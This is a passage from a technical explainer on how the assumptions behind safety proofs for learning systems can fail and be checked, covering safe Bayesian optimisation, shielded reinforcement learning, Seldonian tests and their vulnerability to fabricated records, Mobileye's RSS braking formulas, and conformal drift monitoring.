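With the constant, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function tried at least one unsafe setting. The average was much lower, but an engineer with only one robot does not know whether its function is one of the bad ones. In the second row, the average of 0.86% is within the theorem's 1% limit, but that limit applies to each function, and the worst one had 13%.

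Overestimating the norm to be safe keeps more runs from starting. With the correct norm, 30% of runs never started because the band was too wide to show that any new setting was safe. Doubling the norm raised this to 68%. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody has enough intuition about the norm to say what a cautious value would be.

They accept that constants have often worked in practice. An engineer who can tolerate a few crashes can find a good constant by trial and error, but SafeOpt is intended for cases where even the first trial has to be safe. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a summary for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that engineers currently cannot derive a reliable upper limit on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. Many formulas for the norm exist, but they require knowing the function itself,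 and calculations from a finite number of its values generally give only lower limits.

### A limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues' replacement, LoSBO, does not use the norm. It needs a limit L on how fast the score can change from one setting to another and a limit E on the measurement noise. After a trial at x returns a score y, LoSBO adds a setting x′ to the safe set if

y − E − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

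If the robot scores 66 at setting 3 and the noise is at most 4, the true score there is at least 62. If the slope is also at most 10, settings within 1.2 of setting 3 are safe, as before. The proof takes one line and doesn't use probability.

SafeOpt already assumed a slope limit, so LoSBO removes one questionable assumption and adds only a strict limit on noise. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad estimate now only wastes trials. A programmer can set β to any value, such as 2, without making the search less safe.

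In the same tests, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in only about 2 runs in 10,000, and reached a final quality of 90.9%, better than any version of SafeOpt. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope limit from the test function itself and added 10%, and they used noise with a known maximum. This guaranteed that LoSBO's assumptions held, so the results do not show how it would perform if an engineer had to guess the slope limit.

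A guess about the slope is at least easier to defend than a guess about the norm, because an engineer may be able to work out from physics or a detailed simulation how much the robot's score can drop when a dial is turned by one unit. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the slope of an unknown function is about as hard to estimate as its norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that trials on the real system can't provide a limit on the slope, since those trials would already have to be safe.

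Tokmak and colleagues also give an example that should worry users of LoSBO. Suppose a controller multiplies any deviation from the target by a fixed factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9999, a deviation of 1 mm almost disappears after 100,000 steps. With a factor of 1.0001, it grows to about 22 metres. The score hardly changes over most of the safe range, then drops sharply where the controller becomes unstable. An engineer who estimates the slope from the controller's behaviour in normal use would set the limit on the slope far too low. Engineers can use physics to predict the drop, but only if they think to check for it.

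### Estimating the norm from imaginary functions

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm and estimate it from the trials. Their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit all the measurements so far, then calculates and sorts their norms. It takes a value near the top, about the 80th highest with the settings they used, or a higher one if a neural network trained on norms predicts one. As trials accumulate, the random functions differ less from one another and the estimate becomes tighter.

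The proof uses the same ranking argument as conformal prediction. It assumes that the norms of the real function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution, in which case the real norm rarely exceeds the 80th highest. The calibration cases in conformal prediction were real events, but here a computer generates them, so the proof has to assume that the robot's true score function is typical of what the computer generates. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the real function. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the method, assumes instead that the random functions' norms are on average at least as high as the real function's norm.

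In a test with 200 functions, the estimate was too low for only two. But these functions were also random combinations of kernel bumps, so the test is little evidence of how the method handles functions of a different kind. The method also improved the controller of a real pendulum that a motor keeps upright, and all 30 trials were safe. With the settings used, the theorem guarantees only that, if its assumptions hold, all trials are safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This figure is itself subject to a 1% chance that the random functions were unrepresentative.

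### Shields and pessimistic models

SafeOpt chooses a setting and keeps it for a whole trial, whereas a reinforcement-learning program may choose a new action many times a second. Shielding checks each action before the machine carries it out. The shield uses a dynamics model to predict how the machine will respond, and blocks any action that the model predicts could be unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish shields that replace a blocked action with a prepared one, those that choose the nearest safe action, and those that offer the program only safe actions.

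The shield must check more than whether the next position is safe, because a drone flying fast towards a wall may still be in free space but unable to stop. It needs a backup controller and a set of states in which this controller can keep the drone indefinitely. The shield allows an action only if the backup controller could still bring the drone back to that set afterwards. The braking rules for automated cars use a similar principle. The learned policy can be an enormous neural network that nobody understands, because the proof covers only the shield and the much simpler backup controller.

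The dynamics model does not have to be accurate. Suppose it predicts that a command will move the drone forward by 5 to 15 cm, with 10 cm as the best guess, and the drone actually moves 14 cm. The best guess is wrong, but if the shield has checked that the whole range is free of obstacles, the drone is safe. In general, a wrong model is good enough if

f(x, u) is in F(x, u) for every state x and action u

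where f gives the state that really follows and F gives the set of states the model considers possible. Such a model is an over-approximation. Yang and colleagues call it "well-calibrated", and Krasowski and colleagues call it "conformant" and stress that it has to cover both random disturbances and gaps in knowledge. If a draught pushes the drone 18 cm, the real state lies outside the predicted set and the guarantee is void.

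Bound propagation also relied on over-approximation, but there the verifier had all the network's parameters, whereas nobody knows the parameters of a room with draughts. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe reinforcement learning cannot be applied where no suitable model exists.

One can make the predicted sets very large to be safe, but the shield then blocks almost everything, much as SafeOpt failed to start when the assumed norm was too high. Yang and colleagues' method starts with a pessimistic model and a small safe zone. It repeatedly collects data inside the zone, uses them to shrink the predicted sets, and enlarges the zone, until neither the sets nor the zone can improve. In simulated control tasks, it enlarged the zone without breaking any constraint. Yang and colleagues also prove that such a zone cannot grow beyond what the first model allows unless data from inside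 it give information about the states outside, which requires an assumption about how quickly the system's behaviour can change. A slope limit is therefore hard to avoid even in methods that look quite different from SafeOpt.

### Models that learn and surroundings that change

Goodall's shield learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes and allows an action only if the backup controller can very probably recover from it. Because the risks at each step add up, the shield can accept a risk of only 1 in 100,000 per step if the total risk over 1,000 steps is to stay below 1%. The Gaussian process must therefore accurately estimate the probability of extremely rare errors, which are the hardest to check against data.

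The proof applies once the Gaussian process is properly calibrated, which according to Goodall usually happens quickly. It also assumes that somebody supplies a backup controller, the set of states in which that controller is safe, and a limit on outside disturbances. The method is designed for systems with unknown dynamics, but somebody has to know the system well enough to provide these.

The dynamics can also change after the model has learned them. A robot may carry a heavier load or walk on a more slippery floor than it did in training. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) note that earlier safe reinforcement learning methods often assume fixed dynamics. Their shield describes the robot's motion as a weighted sum of patterns learned in advance and estimates the weights from the robot's recent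 movements. It then predicts the result of each candidate action and adds a safety margin calculated with adaptive conformal prediction.

In simulations with unfamiliar values for hidden quantities such as friction, the shield led to fewer safety violations than other methods. Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on the long-term average cost per step, but they do not guarantee the safety of each run. The limit also depends on how large the model's prediction errors are. A robot that starts a run on ice has to make some moves before the shield can infer how slippery it is, and a fall in the first second hardly affects a long-term average. This may be acceptable for a machine that can get up again, but if the machine carries people, a fixed model pessimistic enough to include ice would be a better basis for a proof. Such a model would make the machine slow on every other surface.

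### Safety tests on recorded data

A hospital that wants to improve its insulin doses cannot let a program experiment on patients, but it has records of what happened under the current doses. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a class of algorithms for such cases and called them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. For an algorithm a that receives data D, the requirement is

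P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where g measures the undesirable behaviour of the policy that the algorithm returns, and the user chooses both g and δ. The algorithm typically divides the data in two. It uses one part to find a promising new policy and the other to calculate a cautious estimate of how well that policy would do. If the estimate is at least as good as the known performance of the old policy, it returns the new one. Otherwise it keeps the old policy or reports that it has found no solution.

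Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithm on a detailed simulation of a person with type 1 diabetes. In 200 trials, it never returned a policy that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward included a penalty for it.

The guarantee holds with high probability, but it applies to an average over days. A policy that causes fewer lows overall could still cause more of the worst ones, unless the user chooses a g that weights those heavily.

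The same applies to a version for chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models to be helpful, then tested whether the average harmfulness of the models' answers was below a limit. The harmfulness scores came from a second model trained on people's judgements of which of two answers was more harmful. A model that passes the test has, with high probability, an average score below the limit, but it may still give a few terrible answers, and the scores may be wrong. Because comparisons between answers determine only differences in score, somebody has to decide separately which score is acceptable.

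### One fabricated record in 1,500

The test for a new medical policy has to use records from an old policy to estimate how well the new one would do. It gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the old one. If the old policy chose a recorded dose with a probability of 20% and the new one would choose it with 80%, the record's weight is multiplied by 4. These factors multiply over a sequence of decisions, so the weight is 1,024 after five such doses and over a trillion after twenty.

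In the plain version of the test, the cautious estimate for n records is

average of (weight × outcome) − b · √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

where each outcome is a score from 0 to 1 and b is the largest value that weight × outcome can take. The formula assumes that all the records are genuine. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked what happens if some are not. They mention a proposed system for treating sepsis whose training data came partly from doctors' handwritten notes. In their analysis, an attacker who knows everything about the test adds records with the highest possible weight and a perfect outcome, so that a policy worse than the current one passes.

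In a poster of the same name, Ozisik and Thomas used data sets of 1,500 records from a simple grid-world, in which a program moves between squares, and a diabetes simulation. In both, adding 49 fabricated records was enough to defeat the plain test. This is because the formula, with δ = 0.05 and 1,549 records, subtracts a safety margin of about 3.11% of b, while the fabricated records add 49/1,549 of b, or about 3.16%.

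One fabricated record was enough to break the more popular version of the test. This version divides by the total weight of the records, which gives better estimates from less data. But a single record with a weight of a trillion counts for more than the other 1,500 together and pulls the estimate close to a perfect score. This version never had an exact guarantee, because dividing by the total makes the records depend on one another, and the inequality in the proof requires them to be independent.

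These figures describe the worst case. A typing error is unlikely to produce the most damaging record possible, and the analysis does not measure how often an algorithm would propose a harmful policy. But a single record can have such a large weight that a less extreme accidental error can still matter. Hospitals also cannot easily spot the bad records, because unusual patients produce unusual data too, and without a model of the disease nobody can say in general which records are impossible.

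Ozisik and Thomas's remedy, Panacea, caps the weights. The user states how many records may be corrupted and how far those records may raise the cautious estimate. With a permitted rise of 0.5, half the scale used in the theory, defeating the plain test took 59 fabricated records in the grid-world and 68 in the diabetes simulation. Defeating the more popular version took 65 in the diabetes simulation, and no number Ozisik and Thomas tried was enough in the grid-world.

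The NeurIPS (2020) meta-reviewer recommended accepting the paper but suggested warning casual readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace medical oversight. One practical reason for the warning is that a hospital using Panacea has to know the maximum number of bad records in its data. If its estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

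## When the physical values in the proof are wrong

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules for automated cars, published in 2017 by Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. A car that follows them should provably never cause a crash, even if a neural network plans its driving. As with the shields used in reinforcement learning, the learned planner drives freely until a situation becomes dangerous, when a much simpler rule takes over. The proof depends on a few physical values, such as how hard each car can brake. Unlike the norm of an unknown function, a car's braking ability is measurable, but it changes with the weather, the road and the state of the car.

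Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted a proof of safety because testing would take too long. They aimed for one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Confirming that rate through road testing would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

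Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to guarantee only that a self-driving car will not cause a crash. The car can still be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has no escape if the car beside it swerves into it. The only way to rule out such a crash is not to drive. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

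### The following-distance formula

Under the first rule, the gap to the car in front must be at least

d = v_r · ρ + a · ρ²/2 + (v_r + a · ρ)²/(2 · b_r) − v_f²/(2 · b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the most the rear car can accelerate during that delay.
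- b_r is the weakest braking the rear car will apply after the delay.
- b_f is the hardest braking the front car is assumed to be capable of.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. The formula describes the worst case the assumptions allow, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating.

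While the gap is larger than d, the planner may take any action. Once the gap is too small, the car has ρ seconds to start braking at b_r or harder, and it keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. On a single lane, every dangerous episode starts from a gap that was just large enough for this braking to prevent a collision, so by induction the car never hits the one in front.

The proof does not involve the neural network, but each type of situation needs its own rule and proof, as Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. In situations that don't have these yet, the learned planner operates without a safety guarantee.

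Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during it, and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², the safe gap is

15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.3 ≈ 39 m

If worn brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the third term rises to 120.1 and the safe gap to about 79 m. The theorem is still true, but a car whose software still assumes 6 m/s² will keep a gap of 39 m. In the worst case, it hits the front car, which has just stopped, at about 18 m/s (64 km/h).

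Mobileye's public web page *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* mentions the "two-second rule" as the way people keep a safe distance. At 30 m/s, two seconds is 60 m. The RSS car may therefore follow more closely than a careful person while its brakes are good, but should stay further back when they are worn.

### Cars that overlap before they stop

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) checked RSS in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. They did so from outside Mobileye, but Intel, Mobileye's owner, funded the research and employed Weast. They confirmed the formula for ordinary situations and found a collision that it does not account for.

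The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens while both are moving. If the rear car has better brakes, its calculated path can pass through the front car and still end behind it.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² comes up behind a lorry travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at no more than 3 m/s². With the response time and acceleration from before, the formula gives a minimum gap of less than 9 m. But if the lorry brakes, the gap shrinks by 5.6 m during the response time and by another 15.6 m before the two speeds are equal, so the car needs about 21 m. Koopman and colleagues' corrected equation also calculates this shrinkage and uses the larger of the two distances.

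The original proof is valid because it assumes, partway through, that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car can. The theorem does not mention this condition, so someone who reads only the result could easily violate it. Hasuo states the condition and calls it "crucial". The condition holds if engineers use one high value of b_f for every vehicle ahead, but it can fail if they estimate b_f separately for each vehicle, which is an obvious way to avoid needlessly long gaps behind lorries.

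### Slopes, curves, tyres and ice

The braking values themselves are a bigger problem. A car can brake only as hard as its tyres grip the road, and the grip is at most the coefficient of friction μ times the force pressing the car onto the road. On a downhill slope of angle θ, gravity also works against the brakes, so the strongest possible braking is

g · (μ · cos θ − sin θ)

where g is 9.8 m/s². If μ is 0.7, this gives 6.9 m/s² on a flat road, and the 6 m/s² in the example is a safe assumption. On a 10% downhill slope it gives 5.9 m/s², so the assumption is already slightly false. On ice with μ = 0.1, the same slope leaves no braking at all, and the car slides to the bottom.

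Turning also uses grip. A car rounding a bend of 200 m radius at 30 m/s needs 4.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Because the turning and braking forces act at right angles, about 5.2 m/s² of the original 6.9 m/s² is left for braking, which makes the safe gap in the example about 12 m longer.

Koopman and colleagues list many other things that can weaken a car's braking, including worn brakes, shallow tread, cold tyres, high tyre pressure and water on the brakes. The opposite problem arises if the car in front brakes harder than expected. Its owner may have fitted better tyres or brakes, or its driver may press the pedal unusually hard. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some on public roads probably can. Since the friction coefficient μ can exceed 1 for some materials, a rigorous proof can assume a limit on μ only if the tyres people may buy are also limited.

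Conditions can also change after braking starts. Brakes lose force as they overheat, a lorry may spill its load, and a dry road may turn to ice halfway down a hill. Even on the same stretch of snowy road, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the rear car, slightly to one side, brakes on ice. A weather service that reports average conditions cannot rule this out, because braking depends on the strip of road under each tyre.

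In the paper's most extreme example, two cars, far apart, go down into an icy valley. The front car slides through the bottom and up the other side, then slides back down and hits the rear car, which could not stop either. The following-distance proof assumes that the front car never rolls backwards.

### Worst-case values and useful cars

An engineer could choose values so pessimistic that they are almost never wrong. Koopman and colleagues calculated how large a gap this would require between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds. The table shows some of the gaps they found, in metres. Each gap is calculated from the worst values within its ranges.

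| Front car's strongest braking | Rear car brakes at 0.05–0.1 g | 0.1–0.3 g | 0.4–0.5 g | 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 664 | 306 | 38 | 9 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 | 338 | 70 | 41 |
| Over 1 g | 727 | 370 | 102 | 72 |

A car that always used worst-case values would stay 727 m behind the one in front. If every car did this, and each was 5 m long, a motorway lane would carry about 120 cars an hour. With gaps of 41 m, it would carry almost 2,000. In practice, other drivers would move into the long gap, and the cautious car would have to brake repeatedly to restore it.

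SafeOpt had a similar problem when its users overestimated the norm, but a robot that refuses to explore does not obstruct anyone. *VLM-CASE* (2026) concludes from the work of Koopman and colleagues that any values fixed at the design stage will be either unsafe or too cautious, and it proposes a way to adjust them while driving.

### Proofs for small operating conditions

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operational design domain, the full range of conditions in which it may drive, into many small "micro" domains. One might be a fairly flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another might be any hill with patches of ice. For each micro domain, engineers prove a safe following distance using the worst values within that domain only. They can also test that worst case on a track. If the car is outside every micro domain, it switches to a defensive mode, which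 usually means stopping.

It is then uncertain whether the car has chosen the right set. Koopman and colleagues leave probability distributions out of the distance formula because, with them, the result would no longer be a proof in the sense they want. They also reject "worst-case" limits that are only probably true, because in their view using them "simply buries the problem".

The choice can be explicitly probabilistic. The car starts with a prior belief about the conditions and updates it with evidence from maps, weather reports, its own sensors and messages from other cars, none of which has to be perfectly reliable. If the temperature is near freezing and it has rained, the car should assume ice before it reaches a bridge, even if it has not detected any. The same reasoning applies beyond braking. A car should slow down sharply when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may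 follow, but city traffic would stop if cars assumed that every parked vehicle hid a child about to run out.

This division of labour is sensible because it shows engineers exactly which claim they still have to support with evidence. But the car's safety depends on choosing the right set. In the table, a car that can brake at 0.6 g or more keeps 41 m behind a car with good brakes. If the road is actually icy and the car can brake at only 0.1 g, it needs 338 m. Detecting the ice on arrival does not help much, because the car cannot widen the gap from 41 m to 338 m in time. It therefore has to predict the ice, and no distance formula covers that prediction. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between sets for future work.

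### Reasonable assumptions about other drivers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues already acknowledged in 2017 that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_f. They answer that nobody can drive without such assumptions. If b_f were infinite, the last term of the formula would vanish and the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In the example with good brakes, the gap would grow from 39 m to 95 m.

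Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, writes that drivers assume the car in front will not brake like a race car, and that an automated car that had to allow for race cars everywhere would be safe but not very useful. If the car in front does brake harder than expected, the fifth rule still requires the automated car to swerve or take other evasive action, provided this does not cause another crash.

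Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since they determine what one driver may expect of another. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, offers an example. According to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one safety model in the regulation assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and maximum braking of 6 m/s² for the automated car and 7 m/s² for the other car. In the RSS formula, assuming 7 m/s² instead of 8 for the front car would shorten the required gap at 30 m/s by 8 m. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes two other models based on the same regulation. One brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds, and the other, which represents a careful human driver, brakes at 7.59 m/s².

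The argument is convincing for other drivers, whose behaviour no engineer controls, but much weaker for the car's own brakes. A regulator can decide that nobody has to expect the car in front to brake harder than 8 m/s², which also helps settle who is to blame for a crash, but can't make worn brakes deliver 6 m/s². If they deliver only 4 m/s², the automated car causes the crash, which is what RSS was supposed to prevent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet roads, ice and snow, but the car still needs some way to determine which of them applies.

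Avoiding blame also doesn't guarantee safety. Hasuo excludes the case in which a comet hits the front car and stops it instantly, because nobody would hold the car behind responsible. That is fair, but the passengers in the car behind would be hurt just as badly as if it were at fault.

### RSS in 2025 and 2026

RSS is already in cars that people can buy. According to Mobileye's annual report for 2025, it limits the decisions of SuperVision, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. The company had delivered more than 350,000 of these systems by the end of 2025. It also plans to use RSS in products that drive without supervision. Mobileye now trains its driving policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, so RSS constrains a learned planner. The company intends to start its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027, as Popa (2026)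 reports in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*.

The annual report also presents the policy as ready for use worldwide because it does not need tailoring to local driving cultures. Weast had written that a safe distance may differ between Germany and Italy, and that engineers can tune the values to local expectations. The formulas can stay the same everywhere while the values change, but a single set of values would be too cautious in some countries or too optimistic in others.

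In March 2026 the certification company TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system as meeting European Union requirements. Mobileye (2026) describes a year-long review of its processes, policies and safety responsibilities. Good processes make it more likely that somebody will notice worn brakes, but they do not establish the value of b_r on a particular day.

RSS also inspired IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of automated cars must consider. IEEE (2026) reports that the working group published a guide to applying the standard in April 2025 and an amendment covering more scenarios and road users in May 2026. The group's voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora. According to IEEE's working-group page, the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system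 and does not cover errors in perception and prediction. A car that misjudges the distance to the vehicle ahead can therefore comply with the standard and still crash.

*ScenePilot* (2026) generates dangerous traffic situations for tests. It finds the normal RSS distances too cautious for this purpose, so it assumes that cars react instantly and brake as hard as physics allows. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the RSS rules to driving functions that run on computers outside the car, where any network delay would count towards the response time. In the example with good brakes, an extra tenth of a second adds about 4 m to the safe gap.

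Others let software choose the values. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, estimates acceleration and braking limits from recorded movements of other vehicles, partly to avoid excessive caution. This suits prediction, but it would be risky in a proof, because drivers rarely brake as hard as they can and the records may contain no emergency stop. *VLM-CASE* uses a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets both images and text, to adapt the safety values to the surroundings. This is close to what Koopman and colleagues proposed, but it makes the guarantee depend on a neural network again. If the model mistakes black ice for a wet road, the car will keep a distance proved safe for a wet road, which is too short on ice.

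## Which assumptions can be checked, and how

A car can measure its braking whenever it slows down, so engineers can partly check the braking assumption in the RSS proof. No measurement can show that an attacker will keep changes to an image small. A check is more useful if it warns the operator before something goes wrong rather than after.

### Four kinds of assumption

Engineers can remove some assumptions by proving more. Murray's certifier, for example, includes rounding errors in the proof, so the proof no longer depends on exact arithmetic. Engineers can test other assumptions on data before deploying a system. Some assumptions concern future events, such as a draught that pushes a drone further than its model allows, and an operator can only watch for these while the system runs. The data that anyone has or could safely collect cannot settle whether the remaining assumptions hold.

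| Guarantee | Assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Certified image classifier | The attacker changes the image by less than the certified radius | None with the available data |
| Verified neural network | The computer does exact arithmetic | Further proof removes it |
| Private training | The program picks the records for each batch independently | Further proof removes it |
| Conformal prediction sets | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases | Test on labelled data before use |
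| Collision-avoidance networks | The other aircraft never turns | Observation in flight |
| SafeOpt | The norm of the score function is below a known value | None with the available data |
| Shield for a drone | The next position lies within the predicted range | Observation in flight |
| RSS following distance | The car can brake at b_r or harder | Observation while driving |

Some assumptions need more than one kind of check. A hospital can label images from its own scanner before it starts using a classifier, but next year's images don't exist yet, so it also has to watch for later changes. Observing a system in use can also fail to test an assumption before it matters. If a guarantee assumes that a car can brake at 6 m/s², slowing gently at 2 m/s² does not show whether it can, and an emergency stop shows it only when the car already needs the full 6 m/s².

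### Counting misses in a labelled sample

The most direct way to check coverage on new data is to label some new cases and count how often the prediction set misses the true answer. Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage and considers 85% unacceptable. If coverage is 90%, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If coverage has fallen to 85%, it wants an 80% chance of noticing, which statisticians call a power of 80%. The number of labelled cases it needs is

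n = ((1.645 · √(0.9 · 0.1) + 0.84 · √(0.85 · 0.15)) / 0.05)² ≈ 250

The square roots measure how much a single case varies by chance at each coverage rate, and 0.05 is the gap between the two rates. On the bell curve, 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, and 20% lies more than 0.84 above it. With 253 patients, the hospital should see about 25 misses at 90% coverage and 38 at 85%. It raises the alarm at 34 or more misses.

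The number of labelled cases needed to tell two rates apart grows quickly as the gap between them shrinks. Telling 89% from 90% takes about 5,700 cases. If the permitted failure rate is one in a thousand, detecting that the actual rate has doubled to two in a thousand takes about 8,000.

Large losses of coverage can be detected with far fewer labels. Three confirmed diagnoses would probably have exposed the failure of the kidney-disease models, whose coverage in a new hospital population was at most 25%. Two or more misses among three patients happen less than 3% of the time if coverage is 90%, but 84% of the time if it is 25%. So even a hospital that cannot afford 250 labels has good reason to pay for a few.

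The hospital can carry out this check before doctors rely on the results, and so before any harm occurs. The check assumes that the labelled patients are a random sample of those the classifier will see, and that their diagnoses are right.

### Comparing old and new inputs

Labels are often expensive, but new inputs are usually free. A two-sample test uses only inputs, comparing old ones with new ones to check whether both could have come from the same source. One version trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Suppose the classifier then sorts 200 inputs it wasn't trained on, half old and half new. If the two sources are identical, it can only guess, and it will get 113 or more right less than 5% of the time. A score of 113 or more is therefore evidence that the source has changed.

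The test assumes that the inputs within each set are independent draws. A hundred images from five patients would break this assumption, since the classifier could learn to recognise the patients. When the assumption holds, the test can raise an alarm before the first prediction.

However, with enough data the test will also detect real changes that are harmless. The shift detectors in Lee's pandemic study flagged all eight tasks, including one whose coverage hardly changed.

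A test that detects no change is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, point out that testing whether two distributions are close can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input variables. A questionnaire with 30 yes-or-no questions has about a billion possible sets of answers, and a few thousand patients cover almost none of them. Practical tests therefore look for particular kinds of difference and can miss others.

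### Betting against exchangeability

A hospital that repeats a test every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Vovk wrote in *Testing randomness* (2019) that all known methods for testing exchangeability as data arrive were based on these martingales.

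The method starts by ranking each new conformal prediction score among the earlier ones. It turns the rank into a p-value, the share of scores that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier p-values were.

An imaginary gambler then bets that this is false. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and after each case the monitor multiplies this wealth by

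1 + ε(p − 0.5)

With ε = −1, the gambler wins when p is low, meaning that the prediction was unusually bad. With ε = 1, the gambler wins when p is high, and with ε = 0, the gambler doesn't bet. If the data are exchangeable, the multiplier averages 1, so no strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

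In the courier example, the postal strike raises the share of misses from 10% to 40%. If the p-values are otherwise evenly spread and the gambler starts with 1 unit and ε = −1, the wealth grows by about 10% per parcel and reaches 100 after roughly 50 parcels. By the time of this alarm, about 20 customers have received a wrong range, compared with 5 in normal times, but it is still early enough to prevent much more harm.

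The monitor bets on ranks, even when the full data are available, because it has to ignore some of the data to detect a violation of exchangeability. According to *Betting on Moments* (2026), any bet that uses the full data and is fair under exchangeability leaves the wealth constant, so it could never raise an alarm.

Long quiet periods are a bigger problem. A gambler who keeps betting on low p-values loses about 4% of the money per parcel while nothing is wrong. After 1,000 ordinary parcels, almost all of it is gone, and the strike would have to last more than 500 parcels for the wealth to reach 100. Real strategies spread the money over several bets, but Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the detection delay of standard methods can still grow in proportion to the time before the change.

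The solution is to start a new gambler at every step and combine the winnings, weighting each gambler so that the limit on false alarms still holds. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and no method with the same false-alarm limit can do better in the long run. In one simulation, the new method detected the latest change about 350 times faster than the standard one. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that their distribution changes only once.

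Exchangeability can also fail without harming users. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive at the hospital, the data are no longer exchangeable, but the predictions may be as good as before, because the program was trained on data from many young adults and their risk is easy to predict. A standard martingale would still raise an alarm.

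The method reweights the earlier scores to match the new mix of inputs, much like reweighted conformal prediction, and uses a martingale to bet against the weighted p-values. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to help. If only the first does, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed, as it would if a new microbe were especially dangerous to children.

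Prinster and colleagues changed this relation in tests on medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors, and measured how many cases it took to raise the alarm. The martingales took between 115 and 192 cases on average. A method that tracked the misses directly, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took between 475 and 813. The martingales are faster because they use the size of every error, whereas the other method only counts the answers that fall outside the prediction set.

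Both kinds of monitor need the true answer for each case, so late diagnoses delay the alarm. The theorem behind the weighted martingales also needed a correction, which does not affect the experiments. Earlier versions of the paper left out an assumption about how each observation may depend on the order of earlier ones, and Prinster and colleagues now give an example with three observations that contradicts the original statement.

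### Tests that come with an accuracy guarantee

A more useful test would ignore changes that make no difference to the classifier. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan developed one under the name testable learning with distribution shift. A learning program receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs. It then either rejects the new inputs or accepts them and returns a classifier, and it has to meet two conditions:

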